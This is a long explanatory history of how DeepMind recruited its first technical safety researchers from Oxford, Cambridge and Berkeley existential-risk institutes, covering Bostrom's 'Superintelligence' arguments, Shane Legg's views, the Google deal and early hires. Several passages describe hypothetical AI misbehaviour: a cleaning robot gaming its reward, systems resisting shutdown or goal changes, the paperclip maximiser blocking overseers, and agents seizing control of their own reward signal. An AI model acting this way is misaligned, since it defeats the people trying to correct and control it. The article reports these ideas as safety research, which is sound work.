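# How DeepMind recruited its first technical AI safety researchers from existential-risk circles

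## What was DeepMind, and what were the existential-risk circles near it?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. In the mid-2010s the company also began hiring for technical AI safety, which covers research on designing, training and testing AI systems so that they do not cause serious harm, but not policy or ethics work. Several of its first safety researchers came from, or worked with, a few small institutes that studied how humanity might go extinct. Those institutes, and the donors, forums and student groups that shared their priorities, made up the existential-risk circles of the 2000s and 2010s.

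### Agents and rewards

DeepMind's signature method was reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A rule called the reward function scores what the agent does. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot might write a reward function that gives one point for every gram of dirt the robot sucks up, without specifying how to clean a floor. The robot starts by moving at random. Training makes sequences of moves that earn points more likely, and after enough attempts the robot heads straight for the dirt.

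Now suppose the robot can empty its own bin. In a room with 50 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans once and stops gets 50 points, while one that keeps emptying the bin on the carpet and cleaning again gets 100, then 150, and so on until the battery dies. The second robot is better according to the reward function. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and this reward function does not achieve that.

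Games suited DeepMind partly because they have built-in scores. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden (2023) lists human-level play on most Atari video games and the defeat of a world champion at the board game Go among the landmarks of the decade. DeepMind achieved both, but its programs were narrow, and the one that beat the Go champion could do nothing else. An AGI in the robot's place could also work out that its owner would object to what it was doing with the bin and might switch it off. Much of the worry about extinction starts from that possibility.

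### The argument of "Superintelligence"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the familiar candidates. By the time DeepMind was hiring, the standard case for adding AI to the list was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a bestseller by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford.

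Some parts of the argument are older than the book. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom adds that intelligence, by which he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, can be combined with any goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it implies that a machine wouldn't necessarily become wise or kind as it became more intelligent. He also argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and nobody switches it off or rewrites its goal, so systems with quite different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist interference. He calls this instrumental convergence.

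Bostrom's example is a superintelligent system whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from intervening, because intervention would mean fewer paperclips. Burden explains why the obvious fix, telling the system to make one million paperclips and then shut down, fails. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, and each recount makes success slightly more probable, so it turns the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

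A wrong goal does little damage while the system is weak, since the owner of the cleaning robot sees the mess and changes the rule. Bostrom thought this would mislead people. In an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website, from about the time of the book, he said that "when dumb, smarter is safer; when smart, smarter is more dangerous." If so, years of good behaviour from weaker systems are poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. He warned that there might be only one chance to get the goal right.

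The assumption most open to challenge is that a superintelligent system would single-mindedly maximise anything. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously do this, and that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would. That seems right about people, but it is less reassuring about reinforcement learning, which trains systems to maximise expected reward.

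Other critics disputed the odds. *Don't worry about superintelligence* argues that it is rational to assume people will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom anonymously told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the top ten existential threats and was a problem for the second half of the century. That timing looks much less plausible now than it did then. Neither objection much weakens the argument about goals, which is about what happens if such a system arrives, not when.

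### The four institutes

Bostrom wrote the book as director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded at Oxford in 2005. The seed money came from a gift to the university by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* puts the gift at over £70 million. A small part of it paid for Bostrom and three researchers, initially for three years. They were to study big-picture questions about human civilisation, and in the early years they worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement.

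The fullest account of what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), one of those three, who warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. AI became central to the institute's work after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general and the chapter on AI outgrew the book. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI. Participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Hassabis gave a talk on behalf of the newly founded DeepMind. The two organisations had therefore met years before either had much of a safety programme.

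FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey, who left a job at Google, in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Their work was mostly theoretical, such as Armstrong's papers on whether one could isolate a powerful system and use it only to answer questions, and on how to make a system indifferent to chosen facts about the world. Dewey told the same interviewer as Bostrom that he still thought the best colleagues were in universities and non-profits, "but that could be changing", because companies like Google were starting to think hard about the future of AI.

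FHI had modest funding for its first decade. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of its money up to 2016 came through Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin for a project on risk in the insurance business, and 20% from private donors. Larger sums came later, chiefly £13.3 million in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy, but Ough also found people who thought much of this was FHI's own fault.

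The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first it planned to build advanced AI itself, safely. It later dropped that plan to work on the safety problems, and changed its name. Its researchers did mathematical work and paid little attention to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on which nearly all of DeepMind's work depended.

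In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had also invested in DeepMind, and he spent millions on research into controlling AI. Like FHI, CSER covered a range of threats to humanity. The two shared staff from the beginning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran FHI's administration, became CSER's founding executive director.

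Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. According to the EA Forum's entry on FLI, the others were Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and Viktoriya (Victoria) Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind. FLI organised meetings, wrote open letters and distributed donors' money, but did little research of its own. In its first years, almost everyone there was an unpaid volunteer.

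### Three networks that overlapped

Academic existential-risk research, effective altruism and the rationality community are distinct. FHI and CSER did the academic research, on university contracts. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, and only part of it gives priority to existential risk. In one of the movement's key early papers, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude. The rationality community is the network around LessWrong, an internet forum about how to think more clearly.

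These circles overlapped, and some of the same people were active in more than one. Ord worked at FHI and also co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006 as part of FHI's outreach. When the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt won a research grant from FLI in 2015, FLI listed his employer as the Centre for Effective Altruism, while the Oxford Martin School counted the same award as FHI's in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. Even so, a post at FHI does not show that someone was an effective altruist or read LessWrong.

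### Puerto Rico and the first grants

The Future of Life Institute's first large project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, which Tallinn paid for. It had 79 attendees, no press, and a rule against repeating what anyone had said. The programme, in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists all three DeepMind founders on the eleven-member scientific organising committee. Hassabis spoke in the session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Legg and Yudkowsky were panellists in the session on the intelligence explosion, after talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and Elon Musk.

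Attendance alone did not commit anyone to a view. The group photograph also includes Google's general counsel and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Helping to organise the event is a stronger sign of interest, and so is signing the open letter that came out of it, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) records that DeepMind's founders signed, along with AI research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The letter's wording was mild enough that signing it did not mean agreeing with Bostrom about extinction.

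Musk, seeing that list of names, pledged $10 million for research. FLI invited proposals, received nearly 300, and on 1 July 2015 announced awards to 37 teams, with Open Philanthropy adding $1,186,000 to Musk's money. FLI has given the total at different times as $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million; the individual awards in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to about $6.7 million. Much of it went to ordinary computer science departments for work on verifying software or detecting when a learning system is out of its depth. Among the institutes, these were the main awards:

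| Recipient | Project | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nick Bostrom, FHI (jointly with CSER) | A research centre on AI policy and strategy | $1,500,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, FHI | Inferring human values from behaviour | $227,212 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, FHI | Which safety work to do first | $119,670 |

The three Oxford awards total $1.85 million, about the same as the $1.8 million that Sandberg reports for FHI's researchers, and more than a quarter of the whole round. This total somewhat overstates Oxford's share, because Cambridge was a partner in the new centre. Evans's project was the most technical of the three. Existing algorithms could infer what people want from their choices, but only by assuming that people choose perfectly. He proposed to drop that assumption and allow for procrastination, impulse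 and bad planning. FHI was also moving toward DeepMind's field, machine learning. The University of Oxford's announcement of the joint grant, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), ended by noting that the institute had open positions for machine learning researchers.

### How few people there were

In about 2014, Bostrom guessed that "probably about six" people in the world were working on the control problem. Other counts are higher because they define the field more broadly, but all are small. The LessWrong post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were about 600 full-time technical safety researchers in 2025, and at first it put the number for 2015 at about 50. A reader who had been around in 2015 replied that he would have guessed 30 at most, and the post's author agreed that 50 was too high.

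The budgets were on the same scale. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and found that FHI and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, spending $1.75 million between them. By 2016 the total was about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations, though part of that rise came from the higher salaries of people who had moved from the institutes to companies.

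Bostrom thought the shortage of people was a reason to act early. In his reply to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that one purpose of funding the field immediately was to recruit top minds, so that they would already be working in it when the problem became clearer, and that the field most needed skills in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The field was so small that a company could matter with only a few hires. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Based on anecdotal reports of its hiring, DeepMind probably had the second largest, with three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived.

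## Why were DeepMind's founders open to hiring people worried about extinction?

Most of DeepMind's safety researchers at the end of 2016 were new, but the company had been linked to existential-risk circles since its founding. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, warned an audience about superintelligent machines a year before he co-founded the company, and in 2011 he called AI his number one risk of the century. At that time most AI researchers thought talk of AGI was silly, and talk of extinction even more so. DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, so they agreed with researchers who worried about it that it should be taken seriously, which few people in university AI departments accepted.

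### The Halloween lecture

Legg, a New Zealander, trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer before starting a PhD in Switzerland in 2003. He studied under Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent that no real computer could run. Legg's thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute, so Legg had a documented tie to existential-risk circles before DeepMind existed.

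On 31 October 2009, while Shane Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London (UCL), he gave a free public lecture at Birkbeck College with the same title as his thesis. According to Lecture List (2009), the lecture was organised by the UK Transhumanist Association, a society of people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Legg ended his outline, which the meeting's chairman David Wood posted in advance (Wood (2009), in *Machine super intelligence*), by asking whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

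About 50 people came to Legg's talk, which *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described two days later. The first 30 or so of his 43 slides were about algorithms and took around 100 minutes. One algorithm was a version of AIXI simplified to run on a real computer. It had learned noughts and crosses and a simple Pac-Man without anyone programming in how to play them well. The next dozen slides were mostly about the brain, and included neuroscientists' predictions that they would understand its reinforcement learning system well before 2020.

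On his last slide, Legg described what he called the Halloween Scenario. He supposed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be extremely fast, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. But there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to design AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

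Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), has made this lecture famous. In an interview with Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby called it the speech that caused the foundation of DeepMind. He said that when a listener protested that Legg had announced a threat to humanity without offering an antidote, Legg turned round, half giggling, and said "How do we stop it?" In an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he said that Hassabis and Legg met at "a safety lecture".

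TIME's 2023 profile of Legg says instead that the two men met as researchers at UCL, and so does Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine 1843. Both versions could be true if they knew each other from work and the lecture brought them closer. But "safety lecture" overstates the focus on safety in a two-hour talk about algorithms and brains that ended with a warning. Mallaby also says that Legg predicted superintelligence for 2030, whereas Wood's notes put the scenario in the early 2020s.

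Wood is the better source for what Legg said, because he chaired the meeting and wrote it up within two days. Mallaby is better placed to say what the lecture meant to Hassabis, having spoken with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where Mallaby works. But this also means the origin story probably relies heavily on Hassabis's memory more than a decade later, when the company had good reasons to want safety to be part of it.

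### Legg's odds

In June 2011, seven months after DeepMind's official founding, Legg answered questions from a LessWrong user who was emailing AI experts about risk. Assuming, as the question did, that no global catastrophe halted progress, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050.

He later told TIME that he had made the 2028 prediction many years earlier, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and had never changed his mind. He said Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, thought he was "pretty crazy" for it. In 2023, both moved their own estimates to much earlier dates.

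The user also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that this depended on definitions, and that humans would probably go extinct eventually anyway. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

That range is too wide to be much of an estimate. The question was about badly done AI, but Legg may have been answering about AI in general. If he meant only badly done AI, his overall estimate must have been lower, depending on how likely he thought people were to build AI well. Still, even 5% is a startling figure from someone who had just started a company to build AI.

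In his other answers, he sounded like someone who had thought about the subject for years without taking a side. He ranked AI as the top risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought the world should spend much more on the problem, but that the main obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

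He was less sure than many of Good's followers that there would be an intelligence explosion. He expected the human team that understood the first AGI to scale it up, and the machine to start improving itself only afterwards. He thought this self-improvement might go very fast, or that diminishing returns might make it impossible.

When the user asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perceptual input and apply what it learned in one game to others. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen. It learned each game separately, so it did not meet Legg's milestone, but the company was clearly heading towards it.

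### The chicken-and-egg objection

The LessWrong user asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they attempt AGI, which is close to asking why anyone should build AGI if the odds might be that bad.

Legg called AI safety a bit of a chicken-and-egg problem, because he didn't see how anyone could make a thing safe without understanding what it was. Researchers, he said, did not agree on what intelligence is or how to measure it, and certainly not on how a human-level AI would work. He thought people could usefully study some theoretical questions in advance, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

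A commenter disagreed, writing that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it. He said researchers could study a space of possible designs, verify that everything in it was safe, and only then start exploring it. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they rule out dangerous reactor designs before construction begins.

But AI researchers in 2011 had no theory comparable to the nuclear physics that nuclear engineers rely on, and deep learning later produced systems whose abilities surprised their builders. So Legg was probably right about what researchers could have known in advance. His objection still doesn't show that anyone should build AGI. If making AGI safe requires understanding it, and understanding it requires building something close to it, one possible conclusion is that nobody should build it. To justify founding DeepMind, Legg needed a further premise, such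 as that somebody else would build AGI anyway. The Halloween Scenario, with its many competing groups, contains that premise.

People without a company to run also had doubts about early theoretical work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a similar point in a May 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell (2011) published. He expected that people working with computers would become better than unaided people at understanding intelligence well before computers could do it alone. He thought there was a good chance that these new tools would make the Singularity Institute's current work moot before AGI arrived.

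The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post that Legg wrote in August 2009, before DeepMind. His impression was that the Singularity Institute would trust only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He called this "betting on one horse", and a highly constrained one. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and drop those that stalled. General ideas about safety would develop in the background until one team began to make serious progress, and the priority would then be to make that team's design as safe as possible.

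Much of what DeepMind did later resembles this plan, including having a small safety group in the same building as the people training the agents. The plan works only if somebody notices the serious progress in time and the team making it is willing to slow down, but it gives safety researchers a job inside an AGI company from the start. Legg agreed with the Singularity Institute about the danger but not about the method, so it makes sense that he would want colleagues who took the danger seriously and would work on systems that actually learned.

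### Thiel, Tallinn and Oxford

Existential-risk circles also supplied DeepMind's first large investment. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, which the billionaire Peter Thiel funded. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted one minute with Thiel. His talk, on using neuroscience as a guide to building AGI, was the first public appearance of the name DeepMind.

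According to *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson's account leaves out Yudkowsky, but Hodson relied largely on anonymous sources, and Hassabis refused to talk to him. If Mallaby's version is right, Yudkowsky helped launch an AGI project even though he had founded the institute that most distrusted them.

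Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. He does not seem to have been worried about extinction. At the previous year's summit he had said that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence takes off, would take too long to come. The money came through people who worried about AI, but that doesn't show that Thiel shared their worry, and he had no obvious reason to press for safety research.

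Tallinn is a different case, because he was both worried about extinction and close to the company, as an investor and a director. He could raise his concerns with the founders at board meetings, but that doesn't mean he had a say in whom they hired.

The contacts with Oxford began almost as early. On 10 March 2010 Legg gave a seminar at the Oxford Martin School, the home of the Future of Humanity Institute. The abstract, in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), is about design insights for AGI and doesn't mention danger. Ten months later Hassabis spoke at the institute's conference. According to the conference report, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed how to steer towards safe AI, but a Google researcher also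 spoke about enormous data sets and academics about machine perception. The programme was broad enough that Hassabis could have spoken there without sharing Bostrom's worries.

Hassabis's views are harder to pin down than Legg's. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd, but shared its assumption that a single leading project gave the best chance of safe AI. He imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working on nothing else. This plan would have required safety researchers, and also that everyone else stay out of the race. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, was more interested in practical problems. *Book Review* notes that while Legg talked about radical life extension, Suleyman talked to nurses and learned that they needed better pagers.

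### The Google sale and the meeting at SpaceX

By 2013 DeepMind needed far more money than its early backers would provide, and Hassabis hated raising it. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson. The founders asked for safety conditions as well as money, and in Mallaby's account Suleyman was the most eager of them to make Google accept an ethics and safety board.

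Descriptions of the conditions vary. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), an interview summary, lists a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. Hodson, citing a person familiar with the deal, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any core AGI technology DeepMind might create under the control of an Ethics Board. Another of his sources said all three founders sat on this board, in which case "independent" can only have meant independent of Google.

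The founders also wanted outside oversight. In 2015 they held a meeting about this at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman were among those who attended. According to Mallaby, Hassabis invited the two men in good faith, and they used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him. Before the end of the year Musk had co-founded a rival, OpenAI. Mallaby's account is sympathetic to Hassabis, and Musk said he acted because he did not trust Google with AGI. *Book Review* calls the oversight plan a complete failure and notes that no such committee exists today.

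The agreement with Google helps explain why DeepMind wanted safety researchers on its own staff. A committee with the legal power to hold back an AGI would still need someone to test whether it was dangerous. Such tests might check whether an agent resists being switched off, or whether it games its objective, like a cleaning robot that empties its dustbin back onto the carpet. In 2014 hardly anyone knew how to run them, so DeepMind would have needed these researchers even if the committee had worked perfectly. The SpaceX meeting must also have made outside experts less attractive, since they might leave with the plans and start a competitor.

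OpenAI also put some pressure on DeepMind. Mallaby told Mounk that OpenAI's founders talked from the beginning about being safer than DeepMind, and DeepMind could not easily answer that without a safety programme. How much any of this affected the hiring is guesswork based on the timing. Legg's 2009 plan already included background safety work, which would explain an in-house group even without a quarrel with Musk.

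### Legg's question for applicants

Legg was well placed to act on his views. In January 2017, when DeepMind had about 400 employees, he led its AI safety work and spent much of his time hiring and deciding what the company should work on next, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a Business Insider profile.

He told TIME in 2023 that when he interviewed applicants, he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many people found such talk "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know how comfortable an applicant was thinking beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job.

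The question selects for people who can discuss AGI without scoffing, whether or not they agree with Legg. An engineer who thought AGI was a century away might do well if the argument interested her, but even a brilliant one might do badly if she dismissed it. Someone from the Future of Humanity Institute would have found the question easy, since it resembled ordinary lunch conversation there. Legg's habit of asking it therefore favoured people from the existential-risk circles, even if he never asked where they had come from. It may also have put off some applicants who decided the risk was too large for them to help build AGI. The people left would be those who, like Legg, took the danger seriously but were willing to join anyway.

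A good reaction in an interview doesn't show whether someone can do safety research. It isn't much evidence of sincerity either, because anyone who had read Legg's answers on LessWrong knew roughly what he hoped to hear. Legg talked this way to many kinds of applicants, including a future chief operating officer, so the habit is weak evidence that he sought out people from these circles. All of this comes from his own recollection, which includes no dates or count of the people he turned down.

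The filter seems to have been loose across the company as a whole. By 2023, an internal group Legg had started for people "passionate about AGI" had around 600 members, about a quarter of DeepMind's employees, and some of the others were surely interested but never joined. But his reaction to a candidate would have counted for much more in a safety group of three or four people whose work he led.

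## Who joined the safety group first, and how did they get there?

In late 2016 Victoria Krakovna, a statistician with a Harvard doctorate, announced on Twitter that she had just joined DeepMind's "AI safety group" along with two others. Business Insider identified them as Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega, and reported that all three were research scientists. The publication couldn't establish when DeepMind had set up the group.

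### When the group began

The earliest possible date for the safety group is 2010, when DeepMind was founded. TIME wrote in 2023 that Legg had led the company's technical safety team ever since. This is probably a loose way of saying that safety was always Legg's subject among the three founders, since Leike remembered that the team barely existed when he applied. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote that they had been arguing that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI, but they could have done so without employing anyone to work on it.

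Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist who had taught in Paris, was at DeepMind before the three recruits of late 2016. On 1 June 2016, MIRI called him a Google DeepMind research scientist in *New paper* (2016), which announced a paper he had written with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He also gave a DeepMind email address on *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), which he and three co-authors first submitted in February. The available copy is a June revision, so he may have updated the address in between. He had therefore joined DeepMind by June, probably by February, and possibly earlier.

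Orseau may have started as a DeepMind researcher who happened to be interested in safety, before the company had a safety group. When the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) publicised his paper with Armstrong, he described the collaboration as one of the first steps towards AI safety research. He probably wouldn't have described it that way if DeepMind had already had a safety team for six years.

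Leike's account of applying is the best evidence. In the podcast interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the technical safety team was then very small and DeepMind was "just building it up". He joined after about six months at FHI, which had hired him in 2016, so he must have applied that year. All three founders interviewed him, which he called atypical. Applicants usually also took a quiz on computer science, mathematics, statistics and machine learning.

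So the group was forming during 2016, probably around Legg and Orseau, and by the end of the year it had a name that Krakovna could use in public. Orseau and the three newcomers make four, which fits the estimate that DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers at the time.

### Krakovna: a founder of an institute

Krakovna has the clearest tie to existential-risk circles of anyone in the group. She writes in *Victoria Krakovna*, a first-person profile from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), that she got involved in the rationality community as a graduate student and became convinced that the long-term future and AI safety were important. This led her to co-found FLI. Organising its events let her meet AI researchers and follow their progress, which drew her thesis towards machine learning. She ended up working on interpretability, the study of how to make machine learning systems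 understandable to people. She joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her doctorate.

She was therefore worried about AI before she became an AI researcher, and she changed her research because of that worry. She also kept her role at the Future of Life Institute. In its year-end podcast, *FLI 2016* (2016), she introduced herself as a co-founder and said she had recently taken a position at DeepMind.

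It is harder to say whether the institute got her the job. All three DeepMind founders had been on the organising committee of its Puerto Rico conference, so they very likely knew who she was. In 2016 she also sat on a panel at an effective altruism conference in Oxford with Hassabis, Nate Soares of MIRI, Toby Ord of FHI and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. She thought the event had done well at connecting local effective altruists with people at DeepMind thinking about AI safety. But DeepMind hired her that year, so she may already have had the offer. In her own account, she credits the events with changing her thesis and doesn't mention an introduction or a recommendation.

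Her reasons for liking DeepMind resemble Legg's old argument that nobody can make something safe without understanding what it is. She wrote that watching AI become more capable informs work on safety. She acknowledged that because she was trying to fix problems with general AI before it existed, many of her assumptions were likely to be wrong, and her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless".

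### Leike: from Canberra to Oxford to London

Leike became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, while he was doing a master's degree in Germany and wondering what to do with his career. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said that he had been "reading a whole bunch of stuff online". He didn't say what, so the quote doesn't show whether he read LessWrong. At the time he worked on software verification, proving that programs do what they should. Then he came across AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, and went to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra to do a doctorate with Hutter.

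Leike joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) because he wanted to keep doing theory. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* lists him among the year's research hires and adds that he later moved to DeepMind while remaining an FHI research associate. He had also written a paper with two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein. The AIXI model of an agent assumes that a computer program could generate the agent's environment, but no program could generate AIXI itself, so the model fails when two such agents interact. The paper describes a variant that can reason about copies of itself and learn to predict them.

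He told Wiblin and Harris that he left Oxford because he had come to think experiments were more valuable than theory, and DeepMind was a better place to do them.

Two DeepMind programs, one that played Atari games and one that played Go, had changed Leike's mind. Both combined reinforcement learning with deep learning, and there was little theory to explain why this worked. Mathematicians could prove how long learning takes when an agent can list every situation in a table. But an agent in a large world has to estimate values with a formula instead, and learning can then fail completely, even in examples with only two situations. Leike could either spend years trying to repair the theory or test existing agents.

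### What AIXI is, and why it appealed to people worried about safety

AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates what it observes. It considers every program consistent with its observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It then predicts the consequences of each possible action under each program and picks the action with the highest weighted average reward in the long run. Nobody can build AIXI because it would have to run infinitely many programs.

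The weights change with experience according to Bayes' rule. If w(ν) is the starting weight of a possible world ν, and ν(h) is the probability of the history h in that world, the new weight is w(ν) × ν(h), divided by the sum of that product over all possible worlds.

Leike's doctoral work was partly about how this goes wrong. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 points per step for sitting still and has never pressed a certain button. The agent gives 95% of the weight to a world in which pressing the button ends all reward forever, and 5% to a world in which pressing it earns 1 point per step forever. Pressing is worth 0.05 points per step on average, so the agent sits still. Sitting still looks the same in both worlds, so the weights never change and the agent never presses the button. If the second world is the real one, the agent earns a tenth of what it could have.

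AIXI can behave like this because its starting weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. This problem also affected Legg's own work, though he still interviewed Leike for the job. Legg and Hutter had defined a machine's intelligence as its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lists maximal intelligence in this sense as equivalent to being optimal under the agent's own starting weights. The agent that never presses the button could therefore get the top score if intelligence were measured with the same weights.

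Leike and colleagues proved that a different rule, Thompson sampling, does better. The agent draws one possible world at random according to the weights, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. In the example, each draw has a 5% chance of picking the world with the good button, so after 45 draws there is about a 90% chance that the agent has pressed it. They showed that the agent's expected reward approaches the best available over time.

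"Best available" obscures a safety problem. If the button ends all reward, the agent will sooner or later press it, yet the agent still counts as optimal under the theorem because nothing it could do afterward would earn more. The proof has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to limit the total reward lost along the way. Neither an agent in the real world nor the people around it can count on that recovery.

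Theorems like these explain much of AIXI's appeal. In 2012 nobody knew what an AGI would be made of, and Leike wanted to work on something general that would not become outdated. AIXI also single-mindedly maximises reward by definition, so researchers can prove what a maximiser would do, though a real superintelligence might not behave this way. Leike later thought he had made a mistake by getting lost in technical details that researchers need to publish a paper but that teach them little about real systems.

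### Orseau: the agent that rewards itself

Orseau used models like AIXI to study how an agent might cheat. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he discussed his 2011 result with Mark Ring, which showed that some advanced agents would take direct control of their own inputs to get the maximum reward. Rats do something similar when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. A cleaning robot of this kind would rewrite the number that records how much dirt it had collected, rather than empty its bin onto the carpet and collect the same dirt again.

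Orseau and Ring also described an agent that has no reason to fake its own rewards, because it seeks knowledge instead. It can't fake new knowledge, since it would already know anything it planted for itself to find. The first version could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau was then finishing a paper with Hutter and Tor Lattimore on a version without this flaw.

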